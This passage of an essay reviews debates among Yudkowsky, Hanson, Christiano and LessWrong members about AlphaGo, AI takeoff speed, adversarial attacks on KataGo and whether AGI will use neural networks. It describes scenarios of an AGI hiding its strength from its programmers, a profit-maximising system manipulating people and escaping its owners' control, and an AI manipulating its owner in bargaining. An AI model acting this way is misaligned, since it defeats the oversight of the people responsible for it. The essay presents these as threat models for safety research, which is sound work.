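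This changes how people should predict a machine. People could guess an early chess program's next move from its habits, such as moving the queen a lot. Yudkowsky argued that the best way to predict a modern chess program is to ask which move will lead to a win. He suggested imagining a time machine that looks into the future and outputs a move that ends in victory. He would apply the same method to a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He would ask what leads to the most paperclips and ignore any ideas about the AI's personality.

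Yudkowsky's third main idea was cognitive uncontainability. A machine is cognitively uncontainable if its best option is one you are not considering. AlphaGo searched through more moves than a person has time for, so it often played one that the professionals had not thought about. In the stronger form, you could not recognise the option as good even if somebody showed it to you. Yudkowsky imagined people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They might see the point of evaporating water, because they know about sweat, but the plans for an air conditioner would look stupid to them because they do not know how pressure relates to heat. Similarly, professionals sometimes understood AlphaGo's moves only much later in the game. Yudkowsky expected far more of this in the real world, whose rules people do not fully know, than in Go.

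Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently capable AGI to hide its strength from its programmers until it was ready to act. AlphaGo also did not look dangerous until it won, but he called this resemblance accidental, because AlphaGo probably had no model of people and played as if its opponent were another AlphaGo.

### Game four

Lee won the fourth game after AlphaGo answered his 78th move with a mistake. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that the result "at least partially invalidated" it. He was surprised, and did not know whether AlphaGo had lost because of a deep flaw or a superficial bug. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for people to understand, but a few really were stupid. He also granted that the games might have been close because of a quirk of Monte Carlo tree search, not because AlphaGo played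 too efficiently for people to follow.

He still applied the idea of instrumental efficiency to chess programs, but he lost some confidence about how soon a machine reaches it. He proposed the name "Kasparov Window" for the range in which a machine is partly superhuman but a person can still learn its flaws and sometimes beat it, and he wrote that this range might be wider than he had thought. MIRI had not studied such systems in much detail, partly because they appear only if an AGI does little or nothing to improve itself, a case MIRI was just beginning to consider.

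A commenter on Hanson's blog thought that talk of bugs was an excuse. In the commenter's view AlphaGo was somewhat better than Lee, and Lee had simply played better that day. DeepMind's later ratings partly support this. If AlphaGo had about an 80% chance of winning each game, the chance that it would lose at least one of five was

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

so a single loss needs no special explanation. However, instrumental efficiency is not about how often a machine loses. It fails if people can pick out a bad move and be right, and in the fourth game they could.

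### KataGo's blind spot

Yudkowsky expected the matter to be settled within a few years, once there were "debugged, unambiguously superhuman" Go programs to study. KataGo, a free program that learned mostly by playing itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary games, seemed to be one. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo, and it found a weakness. In the attack that worked best, KataGo misjudges the safety of a group of stones that forms a ring. The attack succeeded even when KataGo's search made up to ten million visits to positions before each move, so searching longer did not solve the problem.

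The Go expert among the researchers then learned the attack and, without help from a computer, convincingly beat a range of superhuman Go programs. Lee had found a weakness in a single game, whereas the attack on KataGo was a method that a person could learn and reuse.

KataGo's own developers responded by training it on games that used the attack, a technique called adversarial training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

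- They trained the program on positions that people had constructed by hand to show the weakness.
- They trained an attacker, trained the program to resist it, trained a new attacker against the improved program, and so on for several rounds.
- They replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design.

Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none held up when the researchers trained a new attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the earlier ring attack. The program had learned to avoid particular examples of its mistake without correcting the underlying problem. Tseng and colleagues considered Go a favourable setting for a repair because the game is narrow and the programs are extremely strong. They therefore expected robustness to be hard to achieve elsewhere too.

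"Superhuman with bugs" therefore describes KataGo much better than Yudkowsky's original post does. A time machine that output winning moves would not keep falling into the same trap. His comparison with share prices also fails for KataGo. Traders use any published way to predict prices until it stops working, but a trained network has no such competitors to correct it, so its developers have to find and remove each weakness themselves.

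Still, people needed a second program, trained specifically to exploit KataGo, to find its weakness. A spectator at an ordinary game who thinks KataGo has blundered is probably still wrong, as Yudkowsky would have said. Instrumental efficiency seems to hold for the kinds of position a program has met often in training, but it can fail badly when an opponent deliberately steers the game away from them.

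### The foom debate of 2008

The March post also took up an old argument. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated whether an AI could suddenly become far more capable than everyone else, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought this likely. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as saying that it would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and happen in one place, as an AI improved its own design. Hanson expected AI to transform the economy gradually, through many inventions by many people, as farming and industry had done. His example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart meant to use better tools to build still better tools, but his team never came close to taking over anything. Hanson concluded that a few key insights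 are not enough, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions under which one competitor would pull far ahead of the rest, including large differences in resources, designs that depend on a few crucial choices, and little leaking of information between rivals. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added several more conditions, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Both therefore accepted that one team could sometimes leap ahead, but they disagreed about whether this would happen with AGI.

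### Did AlphaGo fit a local takeoff?

In March 2016 Yudkowsky claimed that everything about AlphaGo matched his "local" picture. One company with a big insight, he said, had jumped ahead of the rest, even though it had published how the October version worked. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used very few of the refinements that made the best open-source programs strong. It had reused Monte Carlo tree search and built most of the rest from scratch.

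Yudkowsky made a similar argument about Atari. A single method learned all the games from the screen. DeepMind did not need experts on each game, and no industry grew up in which one company specialised in Breakout and another in Pong. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson in 2008 that AI companies did not trade pieces of software. By his account, Hanson answered that this was because current AI was terrible, and that it would change as the technology improved. Yudkowsky wrote that by 2016 the technology had improved and companies still did not trade software.

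This last point is his best, because it compares something Hanson expected with something that happened. His other points are less clear-cut. He credited the Atari program with superhuman play on "dozens" of games, which is more than DeepMind had reported in its own summary. AlphaGo also drew on expert knowledge of Go, and rival programs were already adopting neural networks, as Brundage had pointed out, so the insight was not exclusive to one company. DeepMind was far ahead partly because it had far more people and chips, and large differences in resources were on Hanson's list.

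Yudkowsky also pointed to the speed of AlphaGo's progress. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that it had taken only five months to get from the first person on Mars to overpopulation. He imagined that a company might later get an exciting result with a more general algorithm, put a great deal of effort and computing power into it, and have something far more powerful five months later.

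He thought that AI would spend very little time near human level because that level is a tiny part of what is possible. He joked that there was a time when AI was about as good as the best Go players, "and it was a week in late January". A rough check against DeepMind's ratings suggests a longer but still short period. AlphaGo rose from 3,144 in October to 3,739 in March, about 119 points a month, and Brundage put Lee at around 3,500. If the rise was steady, AlphaGo passed Lee in early January and was within 100 points of him for about seven weeks. But Go programs had already spent decades climbing through the amateur ranks at about one stone a year. Only the last part of the human range went by quickly, after a rich company started spending money on it.

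### Hanson's reply

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Facebook, and Hanson set out his view on his blog later in March 2016. He accepted that a small team working in secret can sometimes produce a big jump in one product, but argued that such jumps are rare and that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He added that big jumps matter much less to a nation than to a firm, because a nation combines the work of many firms. He expected progress in AGI to resemble a nation's, because an AGI would be competent at nearly every mental task that matters to an economy, whereas AlphaGo had a narrow range of abilities, like an ordinary software product.

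A simple model shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that a system performs many equally important tasks, and an invention makes it ten times better at a fraction $f$ of them. Its total output is then multiplied by

$$1 + 9f$$

If the invention helps with one task in a thousand, the total rises by 0.9%. If it helps with half of them, the total becomes 5.5 times as large. Hanson thought inventions that help with a large share of tasks were very rare in software, while Yudkowsky thought they existed and that the human brain was an example. AlphaGo was a huge improvement on a single task, so it is compatible with both views. The Atari program is slightly better evidence for Yudkowsky because one method worked on many tasks, but the tasks were all video games.

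Hanson gave another reason in an April 2016 conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016). He believed the brain consists of many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may use several of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one. He therefore did not share the feeling that a few more innovations would be enough for human-level AI. He also suspected that young researchers tend to think their field's problems are nearly solved.

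Hanson also said he would be persuaded by data on many software projects showing that some class of AI programs has unusually large jumps together with unusually broad uses. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again said that big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system's performance would persuade him, as would evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

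A commenter on his blog gave a small example of such data. A program had recently beaten the best human players of Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers. The program's rating had risen by about 400 points over the previous year. A couple of changes had added 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and many others had added a little. Arimaa programs had therefore surpassed people in the way Hanson would expect, while Go programs did so in the same period in the way Yudkowsky would.

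Hanson's request for a dataset was reasonable, because two people who each choose their favourite examples are unlikely to settle a disagreement. But his reply also made his view hard to test before AGI exists. If no narrow program can be much evidence about takeoff, that applies to the slow progress of earlier Go programs as well as to AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky returned to the debate in October 2017, after DeepMind announced that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without human games. In a post that MIRI published, he argued that the new program was evidence against Hanson's view in three ways.

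Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that the knowledge people have accumulated in each field would prevent an AI from advancing quickly in many fields at once. But people had studied Go for centuries, and DeepMind built a stronger program, AlphaGo Zero, without using any of their knowledge. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a single laboratory had again pulled far ahead, with a simpler design than before. If nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, he thought, it was because Google had special chips or because DeepMind had expertise that others lacked.

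His third argument was that AI can make rapid gains without improving itself. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being far better than any person. DeepMind had achieved this without self-improving AI, on which he had based most of his case for foom in 2008.

Hanson answered that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that do some things better than people can. For example, computers can sort lists and fit a line through data at superhuman speed. He argued that such tools have not led to AGI because most real problems require complicated combinations of them, and managing that complexity is most of the work. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and saw no reason to think it was the last one needed. He wrote that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that human-level AI might take centuries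 at past rates. He admitted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

Some readers on LessWrong thought that he was treating the result as no evidence at all. Hanson compared it to a terrorist attack. A big attack is some evidence that attacks have become more frequent, but every quiet day is evidence that they have not, and the two may cancel out. His point is correct and easy to check. Suppose that big general tools arrive at random, and compare the hypothesis that they come once a decade on average with the hypothesis that they come twice. The chance of seeing exactly $k$ in a decade, if the average is $\lambda$, is

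$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

| Tools seen in a decade | Chance if the average is 1 | Chance if the average is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 3 | 6% | 18% |

If AlphaGo Zero was the only such tool of its decade, it slightly favours the lower rate. But one of Hanson's critics counted it as a third or fourth success for neural networks, after image recognition and Atari. Three such successes in a decade would favour the higher rate by about three to one. So whether AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky depended a good deal on whether people counted it alone or as part of a series.

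Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said he would be moved by a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. A chess result soon added a little to that record. Under the LessWrong copy of the MIRI post, a commenter called Zvi asked whether the method would work in chess. Another commenter doubted it, because chess rewards fast searching more than subtle judgement. Less than two months later, DeepMind reported that a version of the program had beaten Stockfish, one of the best chess programs, after a day of training. The doubter then estimated that DeepMind's program had used about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, which might have gained as much from the same hardware, but the method had still worked outside Go.

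The argument about accumulated knowledge is weaker than it looks. AlphaGo Zero could do without human games because it could play millions of its own, and the rules determined who had won each one. A machine cannot learn Chinese geography or medicine in this way. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection, writing that Hanson's side might now say the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn. He thought it reckless to rely on this, since people learn such facts from each other and an AI might do the same much faster.

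Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why humans had surpassed chimpanzees. Yudkowsky thought that humans had a better brain design than other apes, and that this small change had made an enormous difference. Hanson thought that humans had mainly gained the ability to build up knowledge through culture, a gain that could happen only once. Peter McCluskey, commenting on LessWrong, had come to favour Hanson's account after reading *The Secret of Our Success*, by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. By his summary, three-year-old children score slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most kinds of intelligence test, and do better only at learning from others. If humans have much better general intelligence, he asked, why is it so hard to see at that age? This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's main historical example, although a brain that matures slowly may not show its advantages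 at three.

Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo either and had lost money betting against such fast progress. He said that reality "held a more extreme position than I did". If he and Hanson both erred in the same direction, the one who was closer did better. But neither had published a forecast in 2008 of how fast Go programs would improve, so it is hard to say how far off each was.

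### Was Go a special case?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in an online discussion in September 2021. He expected AI to transform the economy before anyone built a system that could take over the world. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether AlphaGo counted against this view. Christiano thought it did not, because few people had worked on computer Go and they had spent little money. He wrote that jumps like AlphaGo's happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. He expected companies to invest enormous sums in anything close to AGI, so nobody would be able to get far ahead for so little money.

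Christiano also tried to measure the jump, and in the transcript with Cotra and Yudkowsky he began by arguing that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was only four or five stones better than the programs of 2012, close to the old rate of one stone a year. Yudkowsky found this hard to believe, because going from strong amateur to top professional in four years seemed to him an enormous leap. He suspected that somebody had chosen, in hindsight, a scale on which it seemed smooth. Christiano replied that he was using rating points, that a "stone" was just a name for a certain number of them, and that the graph of the earlier trend dated from before AlphaGo.

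The answer also depends on the starting date. Measured from 2012 the first AlphaGo looks nearly on trend, but it was about four ranks better than the best of the older programs that DeepMind tested in 2015. Christiano then did the calculation for AlphaGo Zero, which stood about 3,200 points above the system of 2012. Programs had been gaining around 200 points a year, so this was

$$\frac{3200}{200} = 16$$

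years of progress in five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play and some more because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences. His estimate rose from five or six years to between seven and nine, and he finally settled on about ten. On this point Yudkowsky was largely right. Even the person who thought that he was overestimating the jump ended up with a decade.

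But Christiano's view predicts big jumps in neglected fields. His explanation fits the evidence better than Hanson's general remarks about software, because it specifies when to expect jumps. It also explains why the steady trend in Grace's 2013 report broke when DeepMind arrived.

Yudkowsky's best response was to ask why the research that leads to AGI must happen in a crowded field. In November 2021, he and Christiano discussed EfficientZero, a new program that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. By one outside estimate, the best earlier method of its kind would have needed about four times as much experience. Yudkowsky at first thought this might refute Christiano's view, since he considered such programs the closest thing to AGI research. Christiano was not very surprised. He said that few people had been trying to build programs that learn Atari games from so little data, and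 that the task had almost no economic value.

Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's whole position assumed that AGI would come from mainstream, profitable research rather than from "a weird corner". Christiano agreed that something like this was "definitely a load-bearing assumption". He expected any line of work that came close to transforming the world to have far more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. He said it would count against his view if important uses of AI came from clever ideas in fields where few people were working. His objection therefore shows that AlphaGo is poor evidence for a sudden takeoff in a competitive industry, but not that AGI will come from such an industry.

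Yudkowsky had a second response that does not depend on competition. Christiano argued that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that a small difference in ability can still make a huge difference to the result, and compared AI to a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons is $k$ times as large as the one before, so after $n$ generations the number has changed by a factor of $k^n$. After 10,000 generations,

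$$0.999^{10000} \approx 0.00005 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.001^{10000} \approx 22{,}000$$

The first reaction has died out and the second has exploded, although their values of $k$ differ by only 0.2%. Similarly, an AI that could almost improve itself without help might have little effect on the world, while a slightly better one might transform it.

Christiano accepted that progress would feed on itself. He described AI that doubles the speed of research, then doubles it again in perhaps six months and again in three. But he expected people to be using AI to speed up research well before it could do the work alone, so they would see the acceleration coming. The Go results don't show which of these two views is right. AlphaGo Zero improved its own play very quickly, but DeepMind's researchers designed its learning method. Yudkowsky had acknowledged this limit during the match, when he wrote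 that AI was "not even in the recursive regime yet".

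## Did they conclude that AGI would be built from neural networks?

AlphaGo alarmed Yudkowsky, but he did not conclude that deep learning would produce AGI. Members of LessWrong discussed this question in March 2016, while AlphaGo was playing Lee Sedol. In *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the user cousin_it wrote that Yudkowsky had probably been wrong to bet against neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach to making AI friendly. Few who replied disputed that neural networks were winning. Most of the disagreement was about what MIRI should do if that continued.

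### MIRI's contrarian route

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written on LessWrong for years about decision theory and philosophy, thought MIRI had always been at a disadvantage in the race to AGI because it had little money and had to choose a design it could predictably make friendly. For this reason he had opposed its going into AI research at all. Another LessWrong member objected that MIRI was not in the race, only "pondering the situation at the finish line". Someone else said MIRI was studying the map and compass while everyone else ran in random directions.

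In a reply to Wei Dai, a commenter, probably cousin_it, argued that AI research had turned out to be more incremental and predictable than people on the forum had thought, so a sudden breakthrough in somebody's garage was probably not the main danger. The commenter suggested that researchers could therefore change course by studying how well modern networks generalise, predicting where these networks would make big gains in the next few years, and working out which parts of alignment those gains would make easier or harder.

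Wei Dai asked what MIRI would do with the answers. He argued that machine-learning researchers had little reason to trust MIRI's judgement about networks, because it had built its reputation among decision theorists and mathematicians. Even if they did trust it, they had strong incentives to keep racing for the next milestone. He thought this plan was so unlikely to succeed that it was not obviously better than what MIRI was already doing. He described MIRI's work as a bet that its contrarian approach to AI would prove much easier or better than the mainstream one, "which is looking increasingly unlikely but still not impossible".

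"Increasingly" suggests that recent results had shifted his view, though he gave no numbers. He thought less of MIRI's bet but didn't advise MIRI to drop it, because he thought the alternatives were poor too. But he was too pessimistic about machine-learning researchers. In June 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, which included Christiano, published a method for training neural networks from human preferences.

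A user called Raiden thought neural networks might well be the easiest way to create a general intelligence, but said it was another question whether they were the easiest way to create a friendly one. Yudkowsky had similarly feared in 2006 that engineers would have powerful techniques they could not use safely. If Raiden was right, the success of neural networks was bad news for MIRI, but it did not show that MIRI was studying the wrong thing.

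One member asked why the type of AI mattered, arguing that only an AI's goals need to be friendly, so its perception could be an interchangeable black box, whether a neural network or anything else. The reply was that an AI meant to respect human preferences must first correctly identify what counts as a human. The member did not see a major problem, since computers could already recognise pictures of people. But recognising people is harder in unusual cases than in ordinary photographs. Those are the cases where failures are likely, as with KataGo, and an AI that acts on the world may create situations unlike any in its training data.

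### Trial and error, elegance and proof

The user Squark thought the real divide was between progress by trial and error and progress by theoretical understanding, rather than "neural networks or not". Squark argued that people used the name "neural networks" for very different algorithms, such as feed-forward networks and Boltzmann machines, more because it was fashionable than because the algorithms worked alike. Squark thought safety researchers should try to shift the balance towards theoretical understanding, because it was much more likely to yield predictable systems with provable guarantees.

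Squark believed that MIRI had correctly identified several important problems, including how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved, and how an AI can reason about a more intelligent successor. Squark was mildly sceptical of MIRI's use of formal logic, and was working on the same problems with complexity theory and statistical learning theory, which also apply to neural networks. AlphaGo was therefore no reason to give up on theory. But Squark did not explain how theorists could shift the balance towards theory when companies were making such fast progress without them.

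The user Houshalter traced the distaste for neural networks to E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who treated probability theory as an extension of logic. Yudkowsky had learned much of his view of reasoning from Jaynes. According to Houshalter, Jaynes had opposed neural networks as unprincipled and preferred Bayesian networks, which represent explicitly how the probability of one thing depends on others. Houshalter summed up this attitude as "non-elegant = bad" and thought MIRI had inherited it.

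Houshalter believed that AI researchers should use whatever works, but also that neural networks could be elegant. One example was weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. Training then reduces

$$L(w) = E(w) + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

where $E(w)$ is the error on the training data, $w_i$ are the weights and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Houshalter explained that a weight of zero is the same as a missing connection, so the penalty favours networks that take less information to describe. The formula also has a standard Bayesian reading. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the weights given the data $D$ is

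$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w)$$

If $E(w)$ is the negative logarithm of $P(D \mid w)$, and before seeing any data you expect each weight to follow a bell curve centred on zero, then taking negative logarithms of both sides of Bayes' theorem gives $L(w)$ plus a constant. Training is therefore a search for the most probable weights given the data, which is a principled method by Jaynes's standards. This justifies how the network learns but doesn't explain what it has learned.

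Another member thought "use whatever works" was a bizarre attitude for anyone who wanted to know that an AI was safe, and accused Houshalter of calling for an AGI that nobody could prove was "non-genocidal". Someone replied that if people could prove anything interesting about a system, it would be too simple to be interesting.

Houshalter's explanation probably accounts for some of the scorn in Yudkowsky's early writing. It accounts less well for MIRI's research. Yudkowsky's main objections in 2006 were that people could not see how a network reached its decisions and could not make it safe afterwards, and an elegant derivation of weight decay does not solve either problem.

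Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on risks to human survival, thought the world had chosen to develop AI based on neural networks, so safety researchers should work out how to make those networks safe. He compared the researchers to nuclear engineers. A reactor is easier to make safe than a nuclear weapon, but engineers who know that people will build weapons still need to find a way to make them safe. Jacob Cannell agreed.

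### Cannell's universal learner

Cannell (2015) had reached this conclusion the previous June in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which contrasted two theories of the brain. According to evolved modularity, a view popular in evolutionary psychology, natural selection equipped the brain with many specialised programs for tasks such as recognising faces and watching for predators. Cannell noted that LessWrong's founding essays relied heavily on this view. He preferred what he called the universal learning hypothesis, according to which the genes supply only the learning machinery, a system of rewards, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else.

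If the brain is a collection of specialised programs, engineers trying to build AGI may have to design an equivalent of each one, but if it is a general learner, they may only have to build and train one such learner.

Some of his evidence came from brains that received unusual input. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That area developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people find their way by clicking and listening to the echoes, and brain scans showed that they process the echoes largely in "visual" cortex.

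Cannell also argued that the human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Evolution can specify every connection in a worm's few hundred neurons, but a human brain has about 100 trillion connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth two bits, which comes to roughly one bit for every 17,000 connections. However, a short set of instructions can still produce an elaborate structure.

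His other evidence was the success of deep learning. Simple networks with general learning rules had come to dominate tests of vision and speech recognition, "and now even ATARI". Cannell thought this proved that simple designs combined with general learning were a path to AGI, and perhaps the only viable one. He was one of the few writers on LessWrong to use DQN as evidence about what AGI would be made of, seven months before the AlphaGo paper. But these results were not proof, since nobody had yet shown that the same approach would work for long-term planning or abstract reasoning.

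A commenter thought Cannell had not dealt with the evidence for specialised modules in the brain. The same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, damage to one region can cause a specific disability such as face blindness, and many young mammals show complex behaviour from birth. The commenter suggested that general learning might be only an inefficient fallback for when the specialised modules fail. They also distrusted the comparison with deep learning, because someone always claims that the brain works like whatever AI technique is fashionable.

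Cannell answered that damage to a computer also damages the software stored on it, so face blindness does not show that face recognition is innate. He accepted that animals with small brains and short lives depend more on built-in circuits, since they have less time to learn. But he considered the ferrets and the blind echolocators decisive evidence against specialised innate circuits in the cortex. These cases do show that the cortex is very flexible. The rewired ferrets may have seen less well because the surgery was crude, as Cannell suggested, or because visual cortex starts with some advantage for seeing.

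He concluded that the arrival of AGI would depend mainly on computing power, and that it might come when researchers could train networks about as large as a brain. A single graphics chip could already train a network with about 10 million neurons and 10 billion connections. He put the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, 10,000 times as many of each, so 10,000 chips might be enough. He thought that a large organisation could soon afford this, and that AGI might be "surprisingly close". He also concluded that Hanson had been closer to the truth than Yudkowsky in the debate about takeoff, because new designs would matter less than content and computation.

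Cannell expected such an AGI to think much as people do, since it would learn in a similar way from similar data. He therefore wanted developers to control the data. They would raise AIs in virtual worlds that had no computers, keep them from knowing that the worlds were simulated, and release only those that behaved well. The tank story in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter illustrates the difficulty of this plan, since the researchers chose every photograph but the network still learned something they had not intended.

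### What could networks not yet do?

Cannell also took part in the January 2016 thread *AlphaGo*, where he saw the result as another sign that AGI was near. He pointed out that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for most other thinking. If networks had gone from superhuman vision to superhuman Go, he argued, they might soon be superhuman at everything. A critic replied that a laptop uses the same circuitry to run a spreadsheet and a video game. Cannell welcomed the comparison, because a laptop's circuitry is universal too. But the comparison also supports the critic's point, because somebody still has to write the spreadsheet software, and universal circuitry does not guarantee that training will find the right program.

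He divided thinking into rapid planning and slow learning from experience. AlphaGo planned with tree search and learned with its networks, while he thought people plan with several connected brain regions and learn with the cortex. Machines had long been good at planning and were now catching up at learning.

He also made a new estimate of the brain's computing power. If each of its 100 trillion connections carries one signal a second on average, the brain performs

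$$10^{14} \times 1 = 10^{14}$$

operations a second, or 100 teraflops. At the maximum rate of 100 signals a second, it would perform 100 times as many. The best graphics chip he mentioned reached 6.1 teraflops, so 17 chips would match the lower figure and about 1,600 the higher one. His calculation from the previous June implies 10,000. Estimates that differ by a factor of several hundred can't support a precise forecast, although even the highest was within reach of a company like Google.

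The critic argued mainly that networks could not learn from a single example, with little guidance, or in changing surroundings, and did not think that larger networks or small changes in design would fix this. In theory a network can compute anything, but so can a program found by trying every possible piece of code, and nobody expects to find AGI that way.

Cannell replied that Bayesian methods were good at learning from single examples, and that researchers were already combining them with neural networks. He knew less about changing environments but expected progress there too. He also thought critics underestimated how much data people use. By age five, a child has taken in perhaps 50 million seconds of visual input. He treated the million images in ImageNet as roughly equal to one million seconds, so the child has had about fifty times as much data.

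Most of the list is out of date in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a network trained to predict text could pick up a new task from one or a few examples in its input, and that larger networks did this better. Language models now routinely learn tasks this way, and they get most of their knowledge from unlabelled text. The critic was wrong about scale, although these models first need far more text than any person could read. Changing environments are still harder. A model can adapt to what it reads during a task, but its weights usually stay fixed after training, so it depends on notes, searches or retraining to keep up. Another member had doubted that AlphaGo's approach would work for automated theorem proving because there was no suitable training data, but neural networks are now very good at theorem proving.

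### Christiano's proposal and Wei Dai's objections

When cousin_it asked whether MIRI should change course, Wei Dai knew of only one other approach that anyone had developed in some detail, Christiano's, which was meant to work with almost any AI technology. In ALBA, the version they discussed, a person trains a weak AI, which then helps to train a stronger one, and so on. The AI only had to want to defer to people's views on moral philosophy and have a rough idea of how they would like to handle uncertainty in the meantime; Christiano did not require it to solve moral philosophy itself.

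Wei Dai doubted that even this was feasible. The AI would have to resist persuasive but wrong arguments, and the first AI in the series, which would be less capable than a person, would have to pass its deference on to the next. He suspected that no human could do that job. Christiano compared the AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks 100 times faster than his boss. He saw no reason why such an employee could not refer philosophical questions to the boss. Wei Dai answered that somebody bad at philosophy may not recognise a philosophical question.

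Wei Dai illustrated the danger with a story and asked readers what they would do. Your AI receives an offer from a trading partner to merge their AI systems into a new, supposedly safer design. Every second you spend thinking weakens your bargaining position. Your AI finds no obvious flaw in the offer but does not know whether you would think it fair after long reflection. It also warns you not to read the arguments yourself, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might manipulate you.

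Christiano liked the example and admitted he had not thought of bargaining this way. He suggested that people could answer many such questions in advance, during training, but was not sure this would work. He still thought that good philosophical judgement and control over AI were separate problems, and that solving both would be at most twice as good as solving the more important one.

Wei Dai also worried about competition. If deference slows an AI down, its owner may replace it, perhaps on its own advice, with one that simply maximises a fixed goal. People who keep control may also use their power to act on mistaken moral views, with disastrous results.

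These objections apply to any powerful AI whose safety depends on a human supervisor, whatever it is built from. Wei Dai could therefore become more confident that AGI would use neural networks without gaining confidence in Christiano's plan.

### Planning for familiar techniques

Christiano wrote most fully about AGI's architecture in an essay of 19 November 2016. He introduced the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI that can replicate human behaviour but involves no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He thought that developers would most likely train such a system by reinforcement learning, and that prosaic AGI should probably be alignment researchers' largest focus.

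He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, but did not claim it was probable. He thought that somebody in 1990 could reasonably have given 10–20% to the same group of methods. He gave several other reasons for working on prosaic AGI. Even if AGI needed new ideas, it would probably use many of the same techniques and raise some of the same problems. Researchers could also start at once, since they already had methods that might produce prosaic AGI with enough computing power.

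Timing mattered too. If AGI came within 15 years, he guessed, an hour of alignment research would be worth about ten times as much as if it came later, and early AGI was also more likely to be prosaic. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of early AGI, which would be prosaic with a probability of 40%, and that later AGI would be prosaic with a probability of 5%. The overall chance of prosaic AGI is then

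$$0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 12\%$$

But if research is worth ten times as much when AGI comes early, the share of its total value that lies in prosaic cases is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05}{10 \times 0.2 + 0.8} = 30\%$$

A researcher could therefore devote a lot of effort to neural networks while thinking that AGI would probably need something else.

Some people wanted to put off research until they knew what AGI would look like. Christiano replied that knowing its details in advance would speed up research by at most a factor of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely design. If four designs are equally likely and you work on one, you have a one-in-four chance of being right. Perfect foresight would therefore make your work four times as valuable, which is a large gain but not a good reason to do nothing until then.

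To show what might go wrong, Christiano imagined an organisation run by a reinforcement-learning system that maximises profit. It might start by selling better and cheaper products, then move on to influencing governments and manipulating people. The law could restrain it and shareholders could collect the profits while it was weak, but once it became more powerful than its owners and the police, nobody could make it serve the owners' interests. He did not think researchers knew how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes rather than maximise an easily measured reward.

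People could agree not to let such systems act on their own, but Christiano expected anyone who broke the agreement to gain an economic advantage. LessWrong members had argued about this in March. A co-founder of a startup that had raised more than $75 million thought that managers and investors were far too afraid of losses to put an untested AGI in charge, and would use it for advice instead. A member who had stressed economic pressure said this argument had already changed their expectations. They then pointed out that companies already trusted trading software with enormous sums, and that one had lost $440 million in less than an hour.

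Christiano knew that some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought nobody could align prosaic AGI without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He replied that it is very hard to show that a problem is unsolvable, because you have to rule out every possible solution. He added that if these researchers were right, it was important to establish this early, since the world would then need to coordinate to avoid building such systems. By this argument, MIRI's pessimists also had a reason to study neural networks.

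### AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification

Eleven months later AlphaGo Zero gave Christiano a working example of part of his own plan, by then called capability amplification. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, compared the two on 19 October, the day after DeepMind's announcement. Both repeat the same cycle. If $p_n$ is the AI after $n$ rounds, then

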